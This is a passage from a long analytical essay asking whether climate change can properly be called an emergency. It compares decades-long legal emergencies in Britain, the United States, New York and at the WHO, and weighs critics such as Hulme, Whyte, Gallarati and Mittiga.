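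Ice sheets should be treated differently. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* distinguishes fast systems, which can tip after even a short time above their threshold, from slow ones, which can tolerate exceeding it for a while. An ice sheet that takes thousands of years to melt is one of the slow ones. Its intervention time does not necessarily end when the temperature first passes 1.5°C, because people may still be able to save it by lowering the temperature soon enough, though nobody can say exactly how soon that is. The advice is to return below 1.5°C before 2100 and below 1°C in the longer run. Each extra 0.1°C and each extra year above 1.5°C makes tipping more likely.

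These thresholds are temperatures, and converting them into dates adds more uncertainty. "A warming threshold is not a timer counting down to a known date," says *Some climate tipping points are being studied far more than others* in Down To Earth. The study behind the article examined 20,736 publications on tipping systems and found that only 8.1 per cent explicitly looked at whether the change would be abrupt, self-sustaining, lasting or irreversible. *Climate change tipping points easier to judge with Maths breakthrough*, from the University of Reading, cites a July 2023 study that suggested the Atlantic circulation could collapse at any time between 2025 and 2095. With a reaction time of 30 years, that range would put U anywhere from about 0.4 to 15, even on the far too generous assumption that people could prevent the collapse until the day it happened.

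Some of the uncertain factors could shorten the time available. Common Dreams' *'A Wake-Up Call'* describes a study that found emissions from thawing permafrost, wetlands, inland waters and wildfires could add 0.2 to 0.4°C of warming this century. The study's lead author says the models that guide climate policy leave this out. Seven of the thirty years that Lenton and colleagues allowed in 2019 to reach net zero have passed, and emissions have kept rising. If it still takes thirty years from a serious start, the world would now reach net zero in the second half of the 2050s.

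### From urgency to emergency measures

Despite its faults, the formula shows that a slow danger can be urgent. A remedy can take nearly as long as the time available, as the example of the invented threshold shows. Whether climate change is actually urgent depends on real estimates of τ and T. These are rough, but if several thresholds lie within a few tenths of a degree, a response that takes decades leaves little or no room for delay.

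It doesn't follow that governments should take emergency measures. Suppose again that a threshold is 35 years away and the world would need 45 years at its ordinary pace. If suspending public consultation on new power lines saved two years, U would fall from 1.29 to 1.23, and the world would still finish too late, though people had given up their say. If ordinary laws that made clean technology cheaper saved fifteen years, the world would finish in time. The problem is equally urgent in both cases. To choose between the measures, people need to know how much time each would save and what they would give up for it, and the formula includes neither.

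The time available also matters. Firefighters with two minutes left can break down a door without asking the owner, while a parliament with five years left can hold debates, an election and several votes, provided it doesn't simply wait. The 2025 report rates mandates, such as bans on future sales of petrol cars and gas boilers, as generally the most effective policies for energy, and parliaments can pass these in the normal way. Lenton and Milkoreit (2025), in *From Peril to Prosperity*, add that such policies need to be reliable in the long term, because shifting regulations undermine trust and slow the change. A temporary emergency order would be a poor way to persuade a company to build a factory that will take twenty years to pay for itself.

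## What happens when governments keep an emergency in force for decades?

Governments have sometimes kept emergency measures in force for decades, including anti-terrorism powers in Britain, American sanctions on Iran, rent limits in New York City and the international campaign against polio. People can check the fear that temporary powers become permanent against these cases. In each one, officials had to apply a legal test before declaring an emergency, and the measures would lapse unless renewed, but the results were very different.

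### Terrorism and the European Convention

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a government to suspend some of the convention's rights during a war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The government may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it may never suspend the ban on torture.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain used Article 15 to suspend part of the right to liberty. A new law let ministers detain foreign nationals whom they suspected of international terrorism but could not deport, usually because the men might face torture or other ill-treatment abroad. Eleven of them took Britain to the European Court of Human Rights. Two had left the country within three months of being detained. The other nine were held without charge in high-security conditions for between seventeen months and just over three years.

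In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the applicants told the European Court of Human Rights that there had been no public emergency, partly because the situation was not temporary. The court disagreed, noting that its case law had never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary and that the one in Northern Ireland had continued for many years. In 1978 it had accepted that terrorism there, already years old, was a "particularly far-reaching and acute danger", and it reached similar conclusions in 1993 and 2001. The court thus accepted that a danger could be both acute and long-lasting, qualities that critics of climate declarations tend to treat as opposites.

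Under the test the judges took from earlier cases, an emergency must be actual or imminent, affect the whole nation and threaten the organised life of the community. It must also be exceptional, meaning that the ordinary restrictions a government can impose for public safety are plainly inadequate. None of these conditions limits how long an emergency can last. The last condition resembles the example of the hospital with the broken dialysis machine, where the emergency continues for as long as the hospital's routine procedures are inadequate.

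But a government can meet this test fairly easily. The judges accepted that an attack was "imminent" because one might come without warning at any time, which is true of many countries in most years. Lord Hoffmann, the only British judge to deny there was an emergency, wanted a stricter test. He thought terrorists could kill many people without threatening the life of the nation, by which he meant its institutions or its existence as a civil community. The Strasbourg judges found it "striking" that no other European government had suspended rights in response to al-Qaeda, but they did not adopt his view and left each government to assess its own danger.

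The men still won because of how Britain had responded to the emergency. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had ruled that the situation did not strictly require the detentions, and the Strasbourg court agreed. According to the summary in Inner Temple Library's *A and Others v United Kingdom (Application No 3455/05)* (2009), the measures discriminated unjustifiably between nationals and non-nationals. Ministers could detain foreigners without charge on suspicions that would not have allowed them to detain British citizens.

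As safeguards, Parliament limited the law to five years, required both Houses to renew it annually, and had a special tribunal review each man's detention every six months. The Strasbourg judges mentioned the yearly review when they rejected the complaint that the measures were not temporary. But Parliament had voted each year to renew the powers, and the detentions had continued. The government let the powers lapse in March 2005 only after it had lost its case in the House of Lords, and it replaced them with milder restrictions that could also apply to British citizens.

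### Temporary measures and temporary emergencies

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a similar treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, sounds stricter than the Strasbourg court. Its *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) says that measures suspending rights must be "of an exceptional and temporary nature" and that a government's main aim must be to restore normal conditions. The Strasbourg judges quoted the first statement but declined to turn it into a rule about emergencies.

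The two bodies disagree less than it appears, because the committee's requirement applies to the measures rather than the danger. A danger could last for thirty years while a government took a series of temporary measures against it, dropping each one when it was no longer needed. The committee wants governments to do something like this, justifying each measure separately from the decision to declare an emergency and limiting it in time, place and content. It also thinks that during a natural disaster, a violent demonstration or an industrial accident, governments can generally manage with the limits on movement and assembly that the treaty allows at any time.

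Governments must tell other countries when they suspend rights, extend the suspension or end it. The European Convention also requires them to report when the measures end, according to a factsheet from the European Court of Human Rights. The UN committee complained that governments had failed to send these notices, though this should be the easiest safeguard to follow because it takes only a letter. Its members had sometimes learned of a state of emergency only while examining a country's periodic report.

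The legal scholar Oren Gross criticised the Strasbourg court in the 1990s, largely over Northern Ireland. He argued that it treated emergencies as brief departures from normal life and kept deferring to governments when an emergency had become "entrenched". The 2009 judgment supports part of his complaint. The judges said national authorities deserve wide discretion because of their "direct and continuous contact with the pressing needs of the moment". That is a good reason to defer to a government in the week after a bombing, but a much weaker one in the twentieth year, when ministers have had time to consult people and try alternatives, and judges have twenty years of evidence about what worked.

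On this argument, judges should trust a government less as an emergency gets older, even if the danger is just as great. The court's own principles allow this, because the judges list an emergency's duration among the factors they should weigh. In the 2009 case they had little need to weigh it, because the measures dated from the immediate aftermath of the attacks. A committee of the International Law Association (2020) notes that real emergencies may call for judges to defer to governments, but that governments also use emergencies as a pretext for other aims. A pretext should at least become easier to spot as time passes.

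The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner suggested looking at neighbouring countries for another kind of evidence. He pointed out that several European countries had faced terrorism for a long time without finding it necessary to suspend rights. Britain may have faced a worse danger, so this doesn't prove that it could have done the same, but it does make it harder to believe that ordinary measures were "plainly inadequate". In a long emergency, there is plenty of time to make this comparison.

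### The oldest emergency in the United States

By declaring a national emergency, the president of the United States gains powers that Congress has set aside for emergencies. The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, argues in a brief that Congress passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976 to limit this practice. An emergency now lapses on its anniversary unless the president has given notice that it will continue. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block foreign property and trade after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad.

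President Carter was the first to use IEEPA, when he declared a national emergency on 14 November 1979 after Iranians had seized American diplomats in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981 under the Algiers Accords (Shafaq News, *In effect since 1979, Trump renews US National Emergency on Iran*). The emergency is still in force more than forty-five years after their release.

In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), President Trump gave two reasons for the latest renewal. Relations with Iran "have not yet normalized", and the two countries are still carrying out the agreements of January 1981. He had given the same reasons in the same words a year earlier, as had President Biden in the White House's *Notice to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2024).

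By November 2026 the United States and Iran had been at war, on and off, since February, and the American navy was blockading Iran's oil exports, according to The Business Times' *Trump signals he may resume war on Iran in 2027*. The notice does not mention the war. Its stated reason, that relations had not yet normalised, was true, but officials can repeat that reason unchanged in a year of stalemate and in a year of war, so it does not show whether they have reviewed the facts.

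There may be a good legal case for the renewal. The Algiers Accords set up a tribunal to settle claims between the United States and Iran, and the tribunal has not finished its work. If some of the orders that carry out the agreements depend on the emergency, ending it could cause a lot of trouble for little benefit. The 1979 emergency would then be a routine legal measure that the president calls an emergency because the statute provides no other term. A separate emergency, declared in 1995, covers other dealings with Iran. When Trump (2026) renewed that one in March, he explicitly distinguished it from the emergency over the hostages.

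Presidents do sometimes end these emergencies. The Brennan Center's list (2026) includes emergencies over Panama (1988 to 1990), Iraq (1990 to 2004) and Libya (1986 to 2004). The first two ended after American troops had removed the countries' rulers, and the third ended after Libya had given up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Nothing as clear has happened with Iran, and no president has specified what "normalized" would mean.

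Congress can end an emergency, but only by passing a law, which the president can veto. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts wrote that, on the government's reading of IEEPA, Congress could therefore restrain the president only with a veto-proof majority. Only two other justices joined this part of his opinion. Justice Kavanaugh replied in dissent that Congress is not a "helpless bystander", because it can refuse to fund a policy, hold up the president's nominees or bargain over other legislation. These tools exist, but members of Congress have to organise against the president to use them, while the president can extend an emergency by signing a page of familiar text. Roberts noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in force.

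### Can a fifty-year-old deficit be an unusual threat?

*Learning Resources* concerned a problem that existed long before anyone declared it an emergency. In 2025 President Trump declared an emergency over what he called "large and persistent" trade deficits, meaning the country buys more from abroad than it sells. He used IEEPA to impose a tariff of at least 10 per cent on imports from every trading partner. The government argued that courts had no power to review his declaration.

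V.O.S. Selections (2025), a wine importer that sued with four other small businesses, argued in its brief that there was neither an emergency nor an "unusual and extraordinary threat". In their complaint, the businesses argued that the trade deficits were longstanding, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump*. A group of economists supported this with evidence that the United States had run persistent trade deficits for fifty years, which their law firm, Jenner & Block, describes in *As President Trump Announces New Tariffs, Federal Circuit Questions Breathtaking Scope*.

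An old problem, like the woman's tumour, can still be an emergency in the ordinary sense. Trump claimed that the deficits had hollowed out American manufacturing, and such a gradual loss could in principle approach a point where it became irreversible. To make the case, he would have had to show that such a point existed and was near.

But Congress wrote a narrower test into IEEPA, which requires a threat to be unusual, and a trade deficit that has lasted for fifty years is hard to describe that way, however harmful it is. The deficit was already familiar when the president declared it an emergency, whereas the hostage-taking in Iran was plainly unusual in 1979, and people got used to that emergency only afterwards.

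The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs on 20 February 2026, by six votes to three. It held that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs at all, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026). The ruling was not based on the age of the deficits. Kavanaugh, who would have upheld the tariffs, agreed that the "sole legal question" was whether tariffs are a way to "regulate" imports.

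So the Supreme Court did not decide whether an old problem can be an unusual threat, and it is unclear whether the appeals court did. Jenner & Block's *Federal Circuit Affirms Invalidation of Trump's IEEPA Tariffs* reports that the appeals court also found that longstanding deficits failed the test, but the Supreme Court's account of that ruling mentions only the power to regulate imports.

The case is more informative about why a government might want to call an old problem an emergency. Congress has passed several laws that let the president impose tariffs, and nearly all of them set limits. Under one, the tariff can't exceed 15 per cent or last more than 150 days. Others require an investigation and public hearings first. In 1971 President Nixon imposed a 10 per cent surcharge on imports, which he called temporary and removed in less than five months. But the government read IEEPA as letting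 the president impose any tariff for as long as he liked.

Kavanaugh thought that these other laws might justify most of the same tariffs "with a few additional procedural steps" that an emergency statute does not require. He meant that the ruling would change little, but his point also shows that declaring an emergency let the president skip those steps. A problem that had lasted for fifty years could probably have waited a few more months for a hearing. Roberts quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 remark that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

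### New York's vacancy rate

New York City's housing emergency has lasted about as long as the one over Iran, but anyone can check whether the condition for ending it has been met. A 1974 state law lets the city declare an emergency if no more than 5 per cent of its rental homes are vacant. During the emergency, a public board limits how much landlords can raise the rent on roughly a million apartments. Every few years the city surveys its housing, and the council must decide whether the emergency continues.

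The city has renewed the emergency every time. In the 2023 survey only 1.41 per cent of rental homes were vacant, the lowest figure since 1968. In 2021 the rate had been 4.54 per cent, less than half a percentage point below the level that would have ended the emergency, so the council had a real chance of losing its powers regardless of its views on rent limits. In 2019 the state legislature removed the law's expiry date, but the city still has to meet the vacancy test.

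American judges had worked out the principle behind such a test half a century earlier. Congress limited rents in Washington after people crowded into the city during the First World War. The Supreme Court upheld the limits in 1921, partly because they were temporary. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that a short-lived measure might be lawful where a permanent one would not be. Congress then extended the law, and a landlord sued. In *Chastleton v. Sinclair* (1924), Holmes wrote that a law which depends on an emergency may cease to operate when the emergency ends or the facts change. Congress could declare that the shortage continued, but the judges did not have to accept this, and they sent the case back for a lower court to determine whether it was true.

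This is a much stronger safeguard than a renewal notice because someone outside the government can ask whether the facts still hold. It also answers part of the argument from contrast. If people may accept a sacrifice because it is temporary, they need a way to complain when it stops being temporary.

The vacancy rate is an imperfect test for ending the emergency, because the rent limits may themselves affect it. Many economists and landlords argue that the limits worsen the shortage by discouraging building and giving tenants a reason to stay in flats they would otherwise leave. If they are right, the limits help keep the vacancy rate below 5 per cent, and the emergency may never end by its own test. Tenants' groups reply that the city was short of housing for other reasons, such as restrictive planning rules, and that tenants would suffer badly if the limits were removed. The survey can't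 settle this because it measures how scarce housing is, not how much the rent limits contribute to the scarcity.

New York may not need the word "emergency" for a condition that has been present in every survey since 1974. A legislature can regulate rents in the ordinary way, as it regulates wages or building safety. The word is still useful because it makes the powers depend on a number that the city has to publish.

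### Polio and the three-month review

Polio is the clearest example of an emergency that experts review often. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared it a public health emergency of international concern in May 2014. The WHO defines this as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries because disease may spread, and that may require a coordinated international response. A committee of outside experts advises the director-general, who decides whether an event meets this definition. The WHO's recommendations, such as vaccinating travellers before they leave an infected country, lapse after three months unless the director-general extends them.

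The polio emergency was still in force at the end of 2025, after more than forty reviews. The WHO's rules were evidently not designed for an emergency this long, since they do not allow temporary recommendations to continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after an emergency begins. For polio, that would have been in 2015.

Critics object that an event can't remain extraordinary for more than a decade, and that the WHO's highest alert will lose its force if it never ends. The committee has acknowledged the concern about length but maintains that the situation is still extraordinary, because the virus continues to cross borders and countries still need to coordinate their response.

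The number of cases gives some support to both sides. Countries reported 359 cases of wild polio in 2014 and only 6 in 2021, when one could have argued that the emergency had worked. By 2024 the number had risen to 99, with 74 in Pakistan and 25 in Afghanistan. A defender of the declaration will say that the last few cases are the hardest to prevent and that relaxing too early lets the virus return. A critic can reply that the virus returned while the emergency was still in force, so the declaration wasn't achieving much by then.

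The emergency has been continued more than forty times and never stopped, which looks like a habit, though the committee's conclusions do change in detail, and that counts against this reading. At each review the committee lists the countries with the virus, and a country can leave the list after a set period without exporting the virus. A government that works hard for a year can therefore free its travellers from the requirements while the emergency continues elsewhere. Nobody has set a comparable test for ending the emergency as a whole, apart from the hope of eradicating the disease.

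### Telling a review from a habit

All of these emergencies had an expiry date or a fixed time for renewal, so deadlines can't explain why some renewals involve a real review and others are just a habit. The frequency of renewal can't explain it either, since the president renews the emergency over Iran about three times as often as New York renews its housing emergency, but learns less each time.

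Suppose the tenant with the burst pipe had kept her neighbour's key. Every November she writes to her neighbour to say that the plumbing has not yet returned to normal and that she will keep the key for another year. This may be true, but the neighbour would want to know what "normal" means, whether anyone else has checked the pipes, and why the tenant still needs a key when she could knock.

New York can say what "normal" means, but the president can't or won't. New York's task is easier because a vacancy rate is easy to measure. A government facing terrorism has no such figure. If it set a limit, such as a number of attacks per year, one bad week could exceed it even after ten quiet years. But the government could still write down in advance what evidence would lead it to end the emergency, and explain at each renewal what had changed since the last one. If the explanation never changes,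 people have a reason to ask for a closer look.

It also matters who reviews the emergency. The president alone decides whether to keep his own powers. In Britain both Houses of Parliament voted each year, but it took judges to find that the detentions were unjustified. South Africa has tried to strengthen the legislature instead. Under its constitution, a simple majority of the National Assembly can extend a state of emergency once, and any further extension needs 60 per cent. This applies Gross's point about entrenched emergencies, since a government has to persuade more members as time passes. But if the danger does last, a minority can block an extension while people still need the powers.

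Officials tend to renew an emergency and its powers together, reasoning that if the danger is still there, the powers should stay too. They often skip the question of whether each power is still needed. The European Court of Human Rights treated the two issues separately when it accepted that Britain faced an emergency with no end in sight but still ruled against it over the detentions. For a danger that lasts for decades, it would make sense to give each power its own expiry date and its own test. A government could then give up a power that was no longer useful without pretending the danger was over, and critics could oppose the power without denying the danger.

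## Does calling climate change an emergency lead to exceptional politics?

Britain, the United States and New York City declared emergencies to gain or keep legal powers. Councils and parliaments that declare a climate emergency usually gain no such powers, but some critics think the word distorts politics anyway. The geographer Mike Hulme made this case in *Climate Emergency Politics Is Dangerous*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in autumn 2019, a few months after the House of Commons approved Corbyn's motion.

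Hulme begins with states of exception, which governments tend to declare over wars, insurrections or terrorism. These can mobilise a whole economy but also threaten constitutional rights. He also warns of a less dramatic danger. People and institutions can only worry about so much at once, so if they hear that only a few years remain to deal with climate change, they will put aside problems that have no such deadline. He asks why nobody declares an emergency over economic inequality or drug-resistant microbes.

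Hulme then argues that a government in an emergency wants a simple measure of progress, which for climate change has become net zero emissions by a certain date. He objects that carbon is a proxy for global temperature, which is a proxy for regional weather, which is a proxy for human well-being. Well-being also depends on many other things, so a government could meet its carbon target and still leave people worse off.

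Hulme thinks a single goal also leaves people with less to bargain over. When a government has several goals, a party that cares about jobs can make a deal with one that cares about forests. If everyone has to meet the same numerical target, he expects experts and central planners to take over and then fail, because the people their policies hurt will push back. One of his examples is the carbon tax that President Macron of France abandoned in 2018.

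Finally, he finds it hard to see how anyone could end a climate emergency, since only meeting carbon targets several decades away would justify it. The emergency would therefore be "quasi-permanent". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, seemed to confirm this a year later when he asked every country to declare a state of climate emergency until it reached carbon neutrality, according to Gallarati (2023), in *Is Climate Emergency a Constitutional Emergency?* Carbon neutrality is at least a clearer exit condition than "normalized" relations with Iran, but many countries don't expect to reach it before 2050.

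Hulme does not ask governments to withdraw their declarations. He considers having them declare several emergencies, which would compete with each other so that none would gain much. He prefers to keep one climate emergency but pursue many goals within it, the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals and their 169 targets. Such a long list would give little help to a finance minister who has to choose between a hospital and a power line. A single target also lets voters tell when the government has missed it.

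The argument combines two separate dangers, that a government will suspend rights and that it will neglect poverty. Suspending rights requires legal powers, but a government can neglect poverty just by focusing on something else. Neglect is therefore the more plausible danger when a declaration confers no powers, though it isn't clear how much the word "emergency" adds to it. Any government with a net zero target might become preoccupied with carbon, and Macron proposed and abandoned his tax before the French parliament had declared a climate emergency.

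### Are the risks worth taking?

In one of two reply letters in *Climate Emergency Hazard* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2020), a professor of public affairs at the University of Wisconsin–Madison accepts that declaring an emergency shortcuts democratic policy-making and may lead people to neglect other problems. The professor calls these risks serious but "worth facing".

One reason is that nobody could focus only on emissions for long. Cutting them involves millions of decisions over several decades, in every part of the economy, by people who also want other things. Recessions, wars and epidemics will keep interrupting. Governments poured resources into the Cold War and the War on Terror but still had other aims. The professor thinks people are much more likely to get distracted from climate change than to become obsessed with it.

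The other reason is how little governments achieved in the previous thirty years. According to the letter, if they treat climate change as one aim among many, the next thirty years will go the same way, with plenty of policies but no deep cuts in emissions. By 2050 they would have to resettle millions of people in a hurry and decide how much sunlight to block to cool the planet. They would probably make these decisions while reacting to a crisis, which is a poor setting for democracy.

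This is a strong reply to the idea that only declaring an emergency threatens democracy, because delay threatens it too. But if distractions will stop people from neglecting everything else for the sake of the climate, they will also reduce the extra effort that the declaration was supposed to produce. The professor's case works best if a few years of unusual attention are enough to pass laws and start projects that would continue after people lost interest.

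The second letter, from a researcher at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, sides with Hulme. It warns that financial regulators are encouraging companies to disclose their climate risks without much thought for how this will affect the poor, who may end up with risks that better-informed people pass on to them. But the letter also says the regulators are acting to prevent a financial crash, not because of the climate emergency as such. So people can pursue climate policy too narrowly without thinking of climate change as an emergency.

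### The fear of a quick fix

The sunlight-blocking technology in the first letter is called solar geoengineering. One proposal is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Some people worry that talk of an emergency makes such schemes more attractive. Replacing the world's power stations takes decades, while the particles could begin to cool the planet much sooner. If people believe that cutting emissions will take longer than the time they have left, a remedy with a short reaction time may look like the only one available. Maloy's worry about fast, improvised remedies applies most strongly here.

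Solar geoengineering would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so people would have to keep it going for as long as they wanted the cooling. One country could start it without the others' consent. Gallarati suggests that geoengineering, like control over water, might lead governments to declare emergencies in their own interest at the expense of international cooperation.

The Wisconsin professor cites the same technology, blocking sunlight, as a reason to declare an emergency, since people who cut emissions early are less likely to need it. Both arguments are reasonable, and which matters more depends on what follows the declaration. People will have less reason to consider blocking sunlight if emissions fall faster, but more if the declaration spreads alarm and emissions stay the same.

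### People who have heard it before

The philosopher Kyle Whyte (2020) argues in *Against Crisis Epistemology* that those who take Indigenous peoples' land or destroy their livelihoods usually say they are responding to a crisis, real or imaginary. He uses the term "epistemology of crisis" for a way of understanding the world in which people assume that their problem is unprecedented, so they think the past has little to teach them. They also assume that it is urgent, so they consider any harm they do to others unfortunate but acceptable.

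He illustrates the first assumption with claims that coastal erosion is leading the United States to resettle Indigenous communities for the first time. American governments have been moving Indigenous peoples since at least the nineteenth century. Anyone who believes the problem is new will overlook what those peoples learned from earlier removals and will not understand why they are suspicious of this one.

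Whyte's example of urgency is from the Cold War, when the United States built dams partly because it felt threatened by the Soviet Union and wanted the energy. In the 1950s, a dam in Oregon flooded Celilo Falls, a major Indigenous fishery. A senator thanked "our Indian friends" for their "great donation", meaning the only way of life that some of them knew.

Climate projects have done similar harm. In the 1990s a Dutch foundation and the Uganda Wildlife Authority planted eucalyptus trees on Mount Elgon to offset emissions from Dutch power companies. According to an account that Whyte quotes, the authority violently drove out the residents after the area became a national park in 1993, and park rangers killed more than 50 people in 2004. The project's coordinators claimed the plantation had improved local people's lives. Whyte also quotes a member of the protest group Extinction Rebellion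 who said in 2020, "We don't have time to argue about social justice."

None of these harms required a climate emergency declaration. The trees on Mount Elgon were planted long before Darebin made the first declaration in 2016. This makes it harder to blame the word "emergency", but it should also worry defenders who point out that declarations confer no powers, because a government can often build a dam or fence off a forest under its ordinary laws. A rule against emergency powers might not have helped the people on Mount Elgon, who needed secure rights to their land and someone to enforce them.

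Whyte would like people to rely less on crisis and more on "coordination", which means building moral bonds, such as kinship, that let people respond to even drastic change without harming one another. He doesn't present it as a complete solution. A defender of urgent action may object that trust takes a long time to build, and that the reaction time for climate change is already long.

But ignoring people can also make it harder to cut emissions. Whyte describes the Site C dam in British Columbia, which he says violated Indigenous peoples' rights and treaties. Its electricity will crowd out renewable energy projects that some First Nations were building, so part of the dam's clean energy may only replace theirs.

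### Is there time for ordinary laws?

Gallarati, a legal scholar at the University of Genoa, accepts that climate change is extremely grave and that dealing with it may involve significant limits on people's rights. But he doubts that it meets the conditions under which constitutions let governments set ordinary rules aside. He finds that constitutions generally require emergency measures to be necessary, urgent and temporary.

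He doesn't think the danger has to be close. If a meteorite will hit the Earth in ten years but people have only a few months to destroy it, he considers the situation urgent, for much the same reason that the woman with the tumour needed her operation this month. But emergency powers also require that it be impossible to wait for lawmakers to act in the ordinary way.

Replacing the energy system may take thirty years, but a parliament can pass a law in one year. So even if little time is left for the rebuilding, there may still be enough for a proper debate, as long as parliament starts soon. Gallarati wrote in 2023 that governments had to carry out the measures needed for the Paris Agreement by 2030, but he thought they still had time to follow normal procedures, "at least for the moment".

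He also thinks ordinary laws can permit severe measures. Governments might one day limit travel, ration meat or restrict the kinds of home people can live in, but a parliament could pass these measures and judges could decide whether they were proportionate. Germany's Constitutional Court said in 2021 that as the effects of climate change get worse, lawmakers will have more room to take such steps. Two years earlier, the Dutch Supreme Court had required the Netherlands to cut emissions by 25 per cent by 2020, but it left the government and parliament to choose how and gave the government no new powers.

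In the United States, some supporters of declaring a climate emergency have wanted the president to use emergency powers. Gallarati describes calls by Democratic members of Congress for President Biden to declare one under the National Emergencies Act. But a similar proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders in 2019 specified that it would not activate any emergency powers. The powers were attractive partly because they would have let a president act without Congress, which had repeatedly failed to pass climate laws.

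Gallarati regards this as a serious danger to democracy. A parliament that could act but doesn't want to is not facing an emergency in the legal sense, and if one minority used emergency powers to get its way on climate change, another could do the same for its own cause. The 2025 tariffs weaken this argument slightly, because President Trump declared an emergency over trade without needing a climate precedent. But they also show that presidents will use such powers for policies they would have had trouble getting through Congress.

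His main objection is that climate change calls for permanent changes. He argues that a government declares an emergency to restore the previous situation, and that this remains the purpose even if the emergency lasts for years. Nobody can restore the old climate soon, and the economy has to change for good. He therefore calls climate change a constitutional crisis, meaning one that requires a lasting change to the constitution. He wants constitutions to include an "ecological parameter" that would put fundamental climate choices beyond the reach of passing majorities.

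It seems too strict to call something an emergency only if the aim is to go back to normal. If a river destroys a town and the residents rebuild it on higher ground, they have had an emergency even though they never move back to the old site. The requirement makes more sense for emergency powers. Temporary powers are the wrong tool for changing the economy permanently, and a government that uses them for this will be tempted to keep them.

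Gallarati's alternative, a constitutional rule, could restrict ordinary politics more than an emergency would, because it would also bind people who are not yet born. Its defenders can reply that amending a constitution usually takes wide agreement and a long public debate, which is much better than a proclamation by one person. But the need for wide agreement also makes an amendment a poor way to end deadlock, since a country that can't agree on a carbon tax is unlikely to agree to amend its constitution.

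He does allow for temporary emergencies over particular problems, such as a severe drought. He would even let a government briefly suspend public participation or landscape rules that hold up renewable energy, for instance to meet an emissions target. Whyte's examples are a reason for caution here, because the people who lost their say would be those living where the turbines would be built.

### Could climate change justify authoritarian measures?

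The political theorist Ross Mittiga describes the most alarming version of emergency politics, as a warning rather than a recommendation. In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2021), he divides legitimacy into two levels. A government has "foundational legitimacy" if it can keep its citizens safe, now and in the future, which includes ensuring they have food, water and shelter. It has "contingent legitimacy" if it uses its power in ways that people find acceptable. Today that usually means respecting democracy and individual rights, though in other periods people cared more about a ruler's religion or ancestry.

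In good times a government can keep people safe while respecting democratic procedures and individual rights. In a grave emergency it may have to choose, and Mittiga argues that safety comes first because people can't enjoy their rights for long without it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, democratic governments postponed elections, banned meetings and stopped people from travelling, often without losing their basic legitimacy. He thinks climate change is an even graver threat to safety. If democratic procedures or individual rights prevent governments from dealing with it, he argues, relaxing those constraints might be legitimate, or even necessary for a government to remain legitimate. His examples of such obstacles are Washington State voters' rejection of a carbon tax and the French protests against higher fuel taxes.

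Mittiga thinks authoritarian measures are legitimate only if nothing else would work at the required speed and scale, they have a reasonable chance of success, and they go no further than the problem demands. A government also can't claim emergency legitimacy if it is itself the main threat to people's safety, as he believes the Chilean government was when it sent armed forces against protesters in 2019.

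Hulme and Mittiga both discuss France's fuel tax, but they draw opposite lessons from its failure. For Hulme, the government failed because it focused on carbon and neglected the people who would have to pay. Mittiga treats the protests as an example of democracy obstructing climate policy. But the protesters defeated a particular tax, and they might have accepted one that returned the money to people who depend on their cars. Mittiga's own conditions allow a government to override the public only if nothing else would work, and a government can't say that until it has tried such alternatives.

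The condition about success is even harder to meet. *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (Mittiga, 2025) reports that there is little strong research on whether democratic or authoritarian governments handle climate change better, and that the few studies available don't clearly favour either. Corruption and economic development seem to matter more. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (Hafner-Burton, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2025) likewise does not treat the type of regime as the main constraint on climate policy. If both papers are right, a government would have no good reason to expect that suspending democracy would lower emissions. A ruler who no longer has to face elections could also abandon the climate programme without anyone being able to object.

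So one can accept Mittiga's ranking of safety above rights and still conclude that it doesn't justify authoritarian measures against climate change now. His comparison with the pandemic is also weaker than it looks, because people put up with pandemic restrictions expecting to get their freedom back fairly soon, whereas climate change will need attention for decades.

Mittiga's 2025 article is a reply to the political scientists Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace, who had accused him of promoting climate authoritarianism. As he quotes them, they accept that the situation is "urgent and dangerous" but deny that it is an emergency, because it is "not sudden and temporary" and "there is time to make laws". He answers with the example of an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth by the end of the century unless people begin a huge joint effort now and continue it for several decades. He thinks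 this would be an emergency and could justify special legal measures.

The asteroid example is a good argument against the claim that an emergency has to be sudden. It is a much weaker argument for special legal measures, since governments could pay for several decades of rockets out of ordinary budgets. Lazar and Wallace's best point is that there is time to make laws, and they could make it without denying that climate change is an emergency. Gallarati reaches the same conclusion using the example of a meteorite, which he calls urgent.

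Mittiga says he does not claim that authoritarian governments have been more successful on climate change and knows of no one who does. In *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025), Lazar and Wallace deny attacking a straw man. In *A Strange Defense of Climate Democracy* (2025), Ellis rejects both Lazar and Wallace's description of climate change as an essentially ordinary policy problem and the idea that people must choose between today's democracies and authoritarian rule.

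Mittiga agrees there are other choices. He hopes for disruptive protest and for citizens' assemblies with legal authority, ideally with members chosen by lot. He considers this more democratic than the present system but admits some people will find it authoritarian. They would have some reason to, because voters can't remove assembly members they didn't elect.

### What governments did after declaring an emergency

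There are now enough declarations to check some of these fears. Gallarati reports that 2,335 jurisdictions had declared a climate emergency by May 2023, including eighteen national legislatures. The campaign's current figure is only slightly higher, at 2,366. He describes the declarations as purely political and says that those adopted so far have excluded extraordinary powers. The European Parliament wrote into its declaration that no emergency should ever be used to erode democratic institutions.

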